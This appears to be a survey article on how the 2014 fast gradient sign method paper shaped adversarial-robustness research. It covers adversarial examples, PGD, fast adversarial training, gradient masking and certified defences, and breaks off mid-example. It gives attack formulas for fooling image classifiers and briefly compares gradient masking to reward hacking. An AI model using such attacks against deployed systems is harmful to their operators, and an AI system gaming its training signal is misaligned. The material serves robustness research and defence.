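# The influence of the fast gradient sign method paper on robustness and AI safety research

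## What the 2014 paper showed

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, then at Google, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a procedure for computing a small change to an input, such as a photograph, that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers call this deliberate change a perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example.

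Researchers already knew about adversarial examples in 2014. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples," a paper from Google that year, added a proposed explanation of why they exist, a way to generate them in a single step, and a method of training on them that required little computation. The single-step attack and the training method became standard tools, but the explanation has been less widely accepted.

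### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The classifier combines these with numbers of its own, called weights, to produce a score for each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. A linear classifier computes each score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the products. A neural network computes many such sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers.

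The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an example whose correct label is known. During training, a computer calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. It then adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change if each *input* number changed slightly. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel value, positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, also computes this gradient quickly.

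### Attacks before 2014

Security researchers were already using input gradients against classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) started from a malicious file and moved it step by step down the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score. Whenever a step went beyond a set distance from the original, they projected the file back to the boundary. They noted that for a linear classifier the gradient is the weight vector *w* at every point. Their main test was malware in PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but not remove them. A linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the classifier and trained a substitute on just 100 samples. Neural networks looked safer in these tests because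 their scores were so flat in places that the attacker had no gradient to follow.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Goodfellow, introduced the term "adversarial examples". For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needs many rounds of computation for each image. The search succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. Perturbations too faint to see made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label assorted photographs "ostrich".

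The stranger finding was that these examples transferred, meaning that examples made for one network also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Examples made for the first network, after slight amplification, caused 43% error on the second, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. They suggested a possible explanation, that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so one lies near almost every input but ordinary data never includes one. They also lowered a small network's test error by training it on a pool of adversarial examples that they kept updating, but the optimiser that generated the examples was slow, which made this hard to pursue.

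### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the picture of scattered pockets and started from the linear classifier. Its score for an input *x* is the weighted sum *w·x*. Adding a perturbation η gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the score moves by *w·η*. Suppose the attacker may change each input value by at most ε. This limit is a bound on the max norm, the size of a perturbation measured by its largest single change. The most damaging choice is to push every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε·sign(w). Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the total shift is ε·m·n. The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the shift grows with their number.

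Some illustrative numbers show the scale. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of that size can take a label from under 1% to over 99%. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then ε·m·√n when all weights have the same size, which comes to about 0.03. Random noise is therefore nearly harmless at a strength where a chosen perturbation is devastating. (The growth with *n* does assume that weights stay the same size as inputs multiply. If they shrink, the shift grows more slowly.)

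Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers favour components that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. Near a given input, then, one can replace the loss *J* with its straight-line approximation and repeat the argument with the input gradient in place of *w*. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

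η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the input. The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the signs and takes one step. In the paper's best-known picture, a step of ε = 0.007 makes GoogLeNet, a large image network, classify a panda as a gibbon. The formula is exact for a two-class linear model, where a step of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate at distinguishing 3s from 7s to 99%, up from 1.6%.

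### The experiments on MNIST

Most of the measurements use MNIST with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. The softmax classifier below is linear. The maxout network is built from piecewise-linear units, and the radial basis function (RBF) network is strongly nonlinear and responds only to inputs close to stored templates.

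| Model | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The RBF network was often wrong but rarely had high confidence in its mistakes, which is consistent with the claim that linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable. It was also a much weaker classifier, and attempts to train deeper RBF networks resulted in high training error. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a general tension between making models easy to optimise and making them hard to perturb. Averaging twelve maxout networks gave little protection, with 91.1% error when the attack targeted the whole group.

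The last row of the table comes from adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current state. The objective gives equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on the perturbed input:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

Because FGSM takes so little computation, the training program can generate new adversarial examples at every step as the weights change. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection. Networks trained that way still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise, because a random perturbation has, on average, no component along the gradient of the loss.

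Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the same size without adversarial training. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reported this as the best result on that version of the task, though statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

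The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to the one-step attack that supplied the training examples. Later, attacks that take many small steps broke networks trained this way. Even against the one-step attack, the trained network remained highly confident in its mistakes.

### Why the same examples fool different models

Separately trained models share adversarial examples, which would be odd if those examples sat in tiny, scattered pockets. Under the linear account, they fill broad regions, because any large enough perturbation that points roughly along the gradient works. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the maxout network's scores along the FGSM direction and found wide, continuous stretches of error. They proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so make the same mistakes.

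"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested its linear account by generating adversarial examples on a maxout network and giving them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both models in a pair were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The gap favours the linear account because the RBF network is the least linear of the three. But the RBF network still agreed with the maxout network far more often than the roughly 11% expected if guesses were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The paper interprets this as a sign that the RBF network has a linear component of its own. It could equally mean that all three models had learned the same patterns from the data, an explanation that later research pursued.

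"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also argues more broadly that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label. It describes what they have built instead as a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally.

### Testing the linear explanation

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the 2014 hypothesis directly. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. The paper introduced an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another, and applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version. On a strict reading of the hypothesis, both ends should lie in the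 same region. Instead, the lines crossed many regions, typically more than lines in random directions did. For one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36. The gradient along the FGSM line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the explanation's core assumption, though they granted that the argument doesn't need exact linearity. FGSM only requires the loss to keep rising along the chosen direction, which can happen even while individual entries of the gradient fluctuate. They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines than ordinary networks. The resistant networks were therefore more linear, which is harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear". This evidence counts against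 that phrase more than against the 2014 derivation, because the formula ε·m·n points to steepness as the cause, and a linear function with small weights is hard to fool.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) also proved a restricted case of the linear explanation in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They studied networks with random weights and inputs of length √d, where *d* is the number of input values. The output and its slope are both around 1, so a step of roughly constant length is enough to flip the answer. The slope barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear on the scale of the attack. They call this a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis, though it covers only untrained networks. The proof also addresses a gap in purely geometric theories. As *Adversarial Examples in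 Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out, high-dimensional geometry can explain why almost every input has an adversarial example nearby, but not why a method as crude as FGSM finds it.

### Fragile features and other causes

The most influential rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small permitted perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust, so networks rely on both robust and non-robust ones.

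The central experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) used training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers perturbed each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a fresh network trained on it classified 63.3% of unmodified test images correctly when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give about 10%. The perturbations must therefore carry real information about the classes. Several groups published responses in the journal *Distill*, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) records that even the initial sceptics replicated and largely extended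 the findings.

Fragile features explain transfer better than a shared linear classifier does, because models trained on similar data find similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples. The 2014 arithmetic still holds. The sum ε·m·n describes how small changes add up to a large one, while fragile features explain why the network has the weights that those changes act on.

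The feature account is also incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation also changed the copies' answers. If it did not, they counted the example as a "bug" of one particular network. On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples at ε = 1/255 left the copies' answers largely unchanged, compared with only 0.2% at ε = 8/255. The bugs occurred where the loss curves sharply, which is the opposite of linear behaviour.

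Other recent work studies the network's internal features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Each feature then interferes slightly with others, and an attacker can change many overlapping features at once so that the interference adds up. The 2014 paper described the same summing across pixels. In toy models with 100 features stored in 20 units, more overlap led to more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also found that overlap alone is enough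 to create vulnerability in synthetic settings, and they present this as complementing other explanations.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class occupy about 10 by the same measure. A set with that many dimensions passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, though even the best had about 250 dimensions. This evidence is a correlation, supported by a simplified geometric model. The 2014 paper's appendix had earlier reported a related result, in which a maxout network classified 98.35% of random-noise images as a digit with more than 50% confidence.

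The cause of adversarial vulnerability is still an open question. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity as one of several proposed causes, alongside evidence that networks are linear only locally.

### What survives

The claim that linearity is the *primary* cause of adversarial examples is not correct as originally stated, but much of the rest of the paper does not depend on it. Measurements show that FGSM works on ordinary networks. The claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions holds for most of those that standard attacks produce. Crawford and colleagues applied small random shifts, rotations and colour changes to such examples, and 95.1% kept their wrong label. When they deliberately built examples that would not transfer, the same changes returned 85.7% to the correct label. This suggests that something like the pockets proposed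 in 2013 does exist, though ordinary attacks at higher strengths seldom produce examples in them.

Adversarial training works as a defence, but it does not reliably improve accuracy on clean images. In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it raised accuracy under a many-step attack at ε = 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 87.8%. The small gain on clean MNIST digits did not carry over to CIFAR-10.

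The "Potemkin village" remark needs the most rewording. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a façade consists of real patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people do not use.

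## Stronger attacks, adversarial training and shared software

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance ε. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can end at a point that harms the classifier less than other points within the limit. An attacker can correct for this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Both the standard attack and the standard defence came from this idea. The extra steps made training computationally demanding, so researchers have kept returning to the single step to reduce the computation.

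### From one step to many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The method repeats FGSM with a small step size α. After each step, it clips any pixel value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they set α = 1 and took 10 steps for ε = 8, which was enough to reach the ε limit while keeping computation manageable.

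They also built a version that pushes the network toward the class to which it assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. An attack that only raises the loss may make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another, whereas targeting the least likely class produces mistakes such as labeling a dog an airplane.

The comparison used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and Inception v3, a Google image classifier. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at ε = 2, the smallest value tested. Accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32, and it neared zero only at ε = 128, where people could not recognise the images either. The basic iterative method produced stronger adversarial examples than FGSM for ε below 48. Its least-likely-class version fooled the network on most images even at fairly small ε.

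Kurakin and colleagues printed their images, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light and classified the photographs. Many adversarial images still fooled the network. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the one-step FGSM examples survived printing and photography best and the least-likely-class ones worst. A likely reason is that iterative attacks produce finer patterns, which this process destroys more easily.

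### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the training into one objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender finds weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted perturbation fools the network. Objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and two groups had applied one to adversarial training in 2015, but with one-step attacks.

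For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after *t* steps, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest permitted one. FGSM is the case that starts at the original image, sets α = ε and takes a single step. No value then moves by more than ε, so Π only has to keep pixel values legal, and the result is otherwise x + ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)). The basic iterative method is PGD started from the original image. Mądry and colleagues instead started from a random point within the allowed range, and in their hardest tests they repeated the attack from many such points.

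The attack was therefore largely familiar, and the new contribution was evidence that it solves the inner problem well. For each of several images, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at widely separated points, yet the final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss. This evidence is empirical, so a low loss under PGD does not prove that a network is safe.

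They replaced each training image with its PGD version and updated the weights as usual, whereas clean images had accounted for half of the 2014 objective. On MNIST, with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, the trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. A normally trained network classified only 6.4% correctly under FGSM. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where training used seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

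The size of the network also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. PGD training was slow because its seven attack steps required seven gradient computations before each weight update. One-step training could replace it with much less computation if the resulting networks could withstand PGD.

### Why one-step training fails

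Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already tried adversarial training on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines and replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples, mostly using the version of the attack that targets the least likely class. At ε = 16, accuracy under that attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Against the iterative version, however, the adversarially trained network was only 1.5% accurate, compared with 0.7% for a normally trained one. Training on iterative examples did not help in their tests either, and they suspected that it needed much larger models.

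They also suggested why clean accuracy fell here when it had risen on MNIST in 2014. Adversarial training may make a network less likely to memorise its training data. That helps on a small dataset, where memorisation is the main problem, but can hurt on ImageNet, where networks don't fit even the training set well.

The same experiments exposed a flaw in using FGSM to test robustness. Some networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to recover the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps. The MNIST classifier from the 2014 paper also leaked labels, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to notice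 among its other errors. Kurakin and colleagues advised researchers to stop measuring robustness with the original FGSM and to use the network's predicted label in place of the correct one.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) identified a more general failure called gradient masking. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples by becoming robust to all permitted perturbations, but it can also do so by bending its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a direction that is unhelpful to the attacker. In the second case, the network looks robust only because the attack produces weak examples.

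They found it in the ImageNet network from 2016. On 1,000 test images, the loss from the one-step attack was 19% of the loss from an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network made errors on 26.6% of one-step examples computed from its own gradient and 36.3% of those computed on a different, undefended network, so the attack worked better without access to the network's weights.

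Tramèr and colleagues then added a small random step before the gradient step, to move away from the distorted region around the image. The error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one gave 58.3%, so a first step in a random direction helped the attack more than one that followed the network's gradient at the original image. They compared this outcome to reward hacking, in which an AI system achieves a high score in a way its designer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed that problem the year before.

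Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot distort the gradients of those networks. For a larger Google network, Inception ResNet v2, this method lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. It gave little protection against an attacker who knew the network's weights and computed the perturbation in several steps.

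### The random start and what it saved

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that a small change could make one-step training work against PGD. They moved each image to a random point within the allowed range before computing the gradient, then took one gradient sign step and clipped the result. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a more restricted random step in training, but their MNIST network reached only 18.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

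The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
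| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues also computed robustness exactly for small MNIST networks, instead of relying on an attack. At ε = 0.1, it was 96.8% after one-step training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training, so masking could not explain the result for these networks.

Single-step training took about 6 minutes to bring a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD, whereas the original PGD code needed almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speed-up came from two general techniques, a learning rate that rises and then falls and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the single step itself made training not quite three times faster. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, single-step training reached 43% robust accuracy in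 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the weights.

### Sudden collapse

The zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting, a term introduced by Wong and colleagues. A network gains robustness for many passes through the data, then suddenly loses nearly all of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around the 23rd pass. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, but accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a researcher who tested only with FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

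A random start only delays the problem until perturbations are larger. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training with every pixel forced to change by exactly ε, up or down, which removes that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average. When both methods used early stopping, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost as high as the 45.60% with a random start.

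Shorter steps help because FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation only if the gradient is constant across the allowed range, as in the linear approximation from 2014. During the collapse, the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point became misaligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps them aligned. It prevented collapse at larger ε, but computing it takes much of the time that the single step saves.

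In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255, using FGSM at different strengths. The network still resisted steps of 6/255 but failed at 2/255, so it had learned to handle only the particular distances at which training examples appeared. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder form on ImageNet in 2016 and drew ε at random for each image to avoid it. SORA instead adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss by comparing two gradients that training already computes. A related measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

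Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the weights kept during training, accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46%. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Training on one-step examples therefore provides almost no signal to move the weights back.

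Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. It works with a training method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. That method collapsed in half its runs without the reset and in none of its four CIFAR-10 runs with it, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset does not work with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

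Other explanations focus on what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features it previously shared between classes. This loss could be a cause of the collapse or a result of it.

### One-step training compared with PGD in 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty fast methods with the same networks, data and schedule. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs on perturbed images, and LIET (2025) removes label information during training.

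| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero here because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint. The random-start result varied by more than five points between runs. Pan and Yao concluded that good one-step methods match or beat PGD training. However, the one-step methods also used averaged weights, so the last row is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD in less than half the time. GradAlign took 94 minutes, almost as long as PGD.

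A method that works on one dataset may not work on another. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT fell to 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaged weights. Pan later reported 27.15% on the same dataset for the penalty-based method, with retuned penalty strengths and about half the computation of PGD. The reset never triggered in those runs, so the result came from the penalties.

### CleverHans and standard attack code

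As attacks multiplied, researchers needed to know whether a model scored well because its defence was strong or because the attack was badly programmed. CleverHans, an open-source library begun in 2016, addressed this by giving everyone the same attack code. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version. The report's 26 authors came from Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and more than a dozen other institutions, and included Goodfellow, Kurakin and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking defences.

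A user supplies a model and an input, and the library returns an adversarial example. For FGSM, the main setting is ε. The library also offers adversarial training with the method from the 2014 paper. To keep published scores comparable, its developers release any bug fix that changes a benchmark result as a new major version, and they ask researchers to report the version number and every attack setting.

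The report's printed FGSM formula shows why shared code is useful. It leaves out the sign function, so anyone who programmed the attack from that page would get a different one. But shared code cannot ensure that researchers choose a suitable attack. The report's example sentence for describing a result gives 97.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, with no other attack. Label leaking and gradient masking can both produce such a score in a network that PGD would defeat.

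Other libraries with the same purpose soon followed. Jonas Rauber, another CleverHans contributor, released Foolbox with colleagues in Tübingen in 2017, and IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018.

### The 2017 competition and the size of the field

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks that had to work without access to the defending networks, or defences that had to classify ImageNet-style images altered by every submitted attack. Papernot and colleagues record that an iterated form of FGSM with momentum won both attack tracks. Momentum means that each step keeps part of the previous steps' direction. The winning attack computed its perturbations against several networks at once.

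Tramèr and colleagues entered their ensemble-trained network as a baseline defence. It came first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, and most of the final entries built on it. The winner, which removed noise from images before classifying them, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective attack. Another team's defence, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to the baseline network, stayed above 53.6% against every attack. The contest ranked defences by average accuracy, although a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

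Research on adversarial examples kept growing. Carlini's public list of papers on the subject held 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, and a group at Waseda University has continued it. The list covers the whole subject, including work that descends from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper or from earlier security research, so it cannot show how many of those papers would exist without FGSM.

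Citation counts have a similar weakness, because they combine papers that use a method, criticise it or mention it in an introduction. They also hide disagreements about credit. Pan and Yao call the 2014 method the first adversarial training, whereas Tramèr and colleagues credit the idea to the 2013 paper, yet each adds one citation to the 2014 paper's count. The attacks themselves are more direct evidence of influence. Of the eleven in CleverHans 2.1.0, one is FGSM and three others (the basic iterative method, PGD and the momentum method) repeat its gradient sign step.

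## Certified defences and robustness benchmarks

A robust-accuracy score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. If a defence hides the gradient, PGD can fail even though adversarial examples exist well within ε. Some researchers responded by building classifiers that come with a proof that no perturbation of a given size changes the prediction, while others built benchmarks that run the same strong attacks on every model.

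### Defences that failed under better attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The developers had claimed, without proof, that their defences would hold even against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design denies the attacker a usable gradient. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. One of them, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with the original claims.

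Some of the broken defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using an operation with no useful gradient. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues could compute the gradient as if cleaning left the image unchanged, while still running the cleaning operation to get the network's answer. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gives a slightly wrong gradient that still leads to an adversarial example after enough iterations. Against defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

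They also described five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the network beat attacks with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these five signs of gradient obfuscation as sufficient evidence of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected that the signs miss some cases in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022).

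*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which Goodfellow co-wrote, is the field's main guidance on testing. It recommends that developers state a threat model, meaning the limits on what an attacker may change and know. Developers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and then try to break it with adaptive attacks, which target that particular defence. The paper warns against relying on FGSM alone, because it was "never intended to be a strong attack". It also gives a reason to search for worst cases when there is no attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

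Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences it studied. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original defence papers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

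### Carrying a range through the network

Even a thorough attack can miss an adversarial example. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an image of a handwritten 8. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no perturbation within ε = 0.1 that made the network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify it as a 2.

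A certified defence replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that checking exactly whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete for common networks, so the computation can become impractical as networks grow. Interval bound propagation is faster but approximate. It works through the network one layer at a time, computing for each unit a range that is certain to contain every value the unit could take.

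For a weighted sum, the centre of the new range is the sum evaluated at the old centres. The new half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the first layer, every old half-width is ε, so the new one is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is the shift ε·m·n from the 2014 paper, used here as a limit on how far an attacker can move the weighted sum.

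A network with two inputs shows the procedure. It has two hidden units and a final score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

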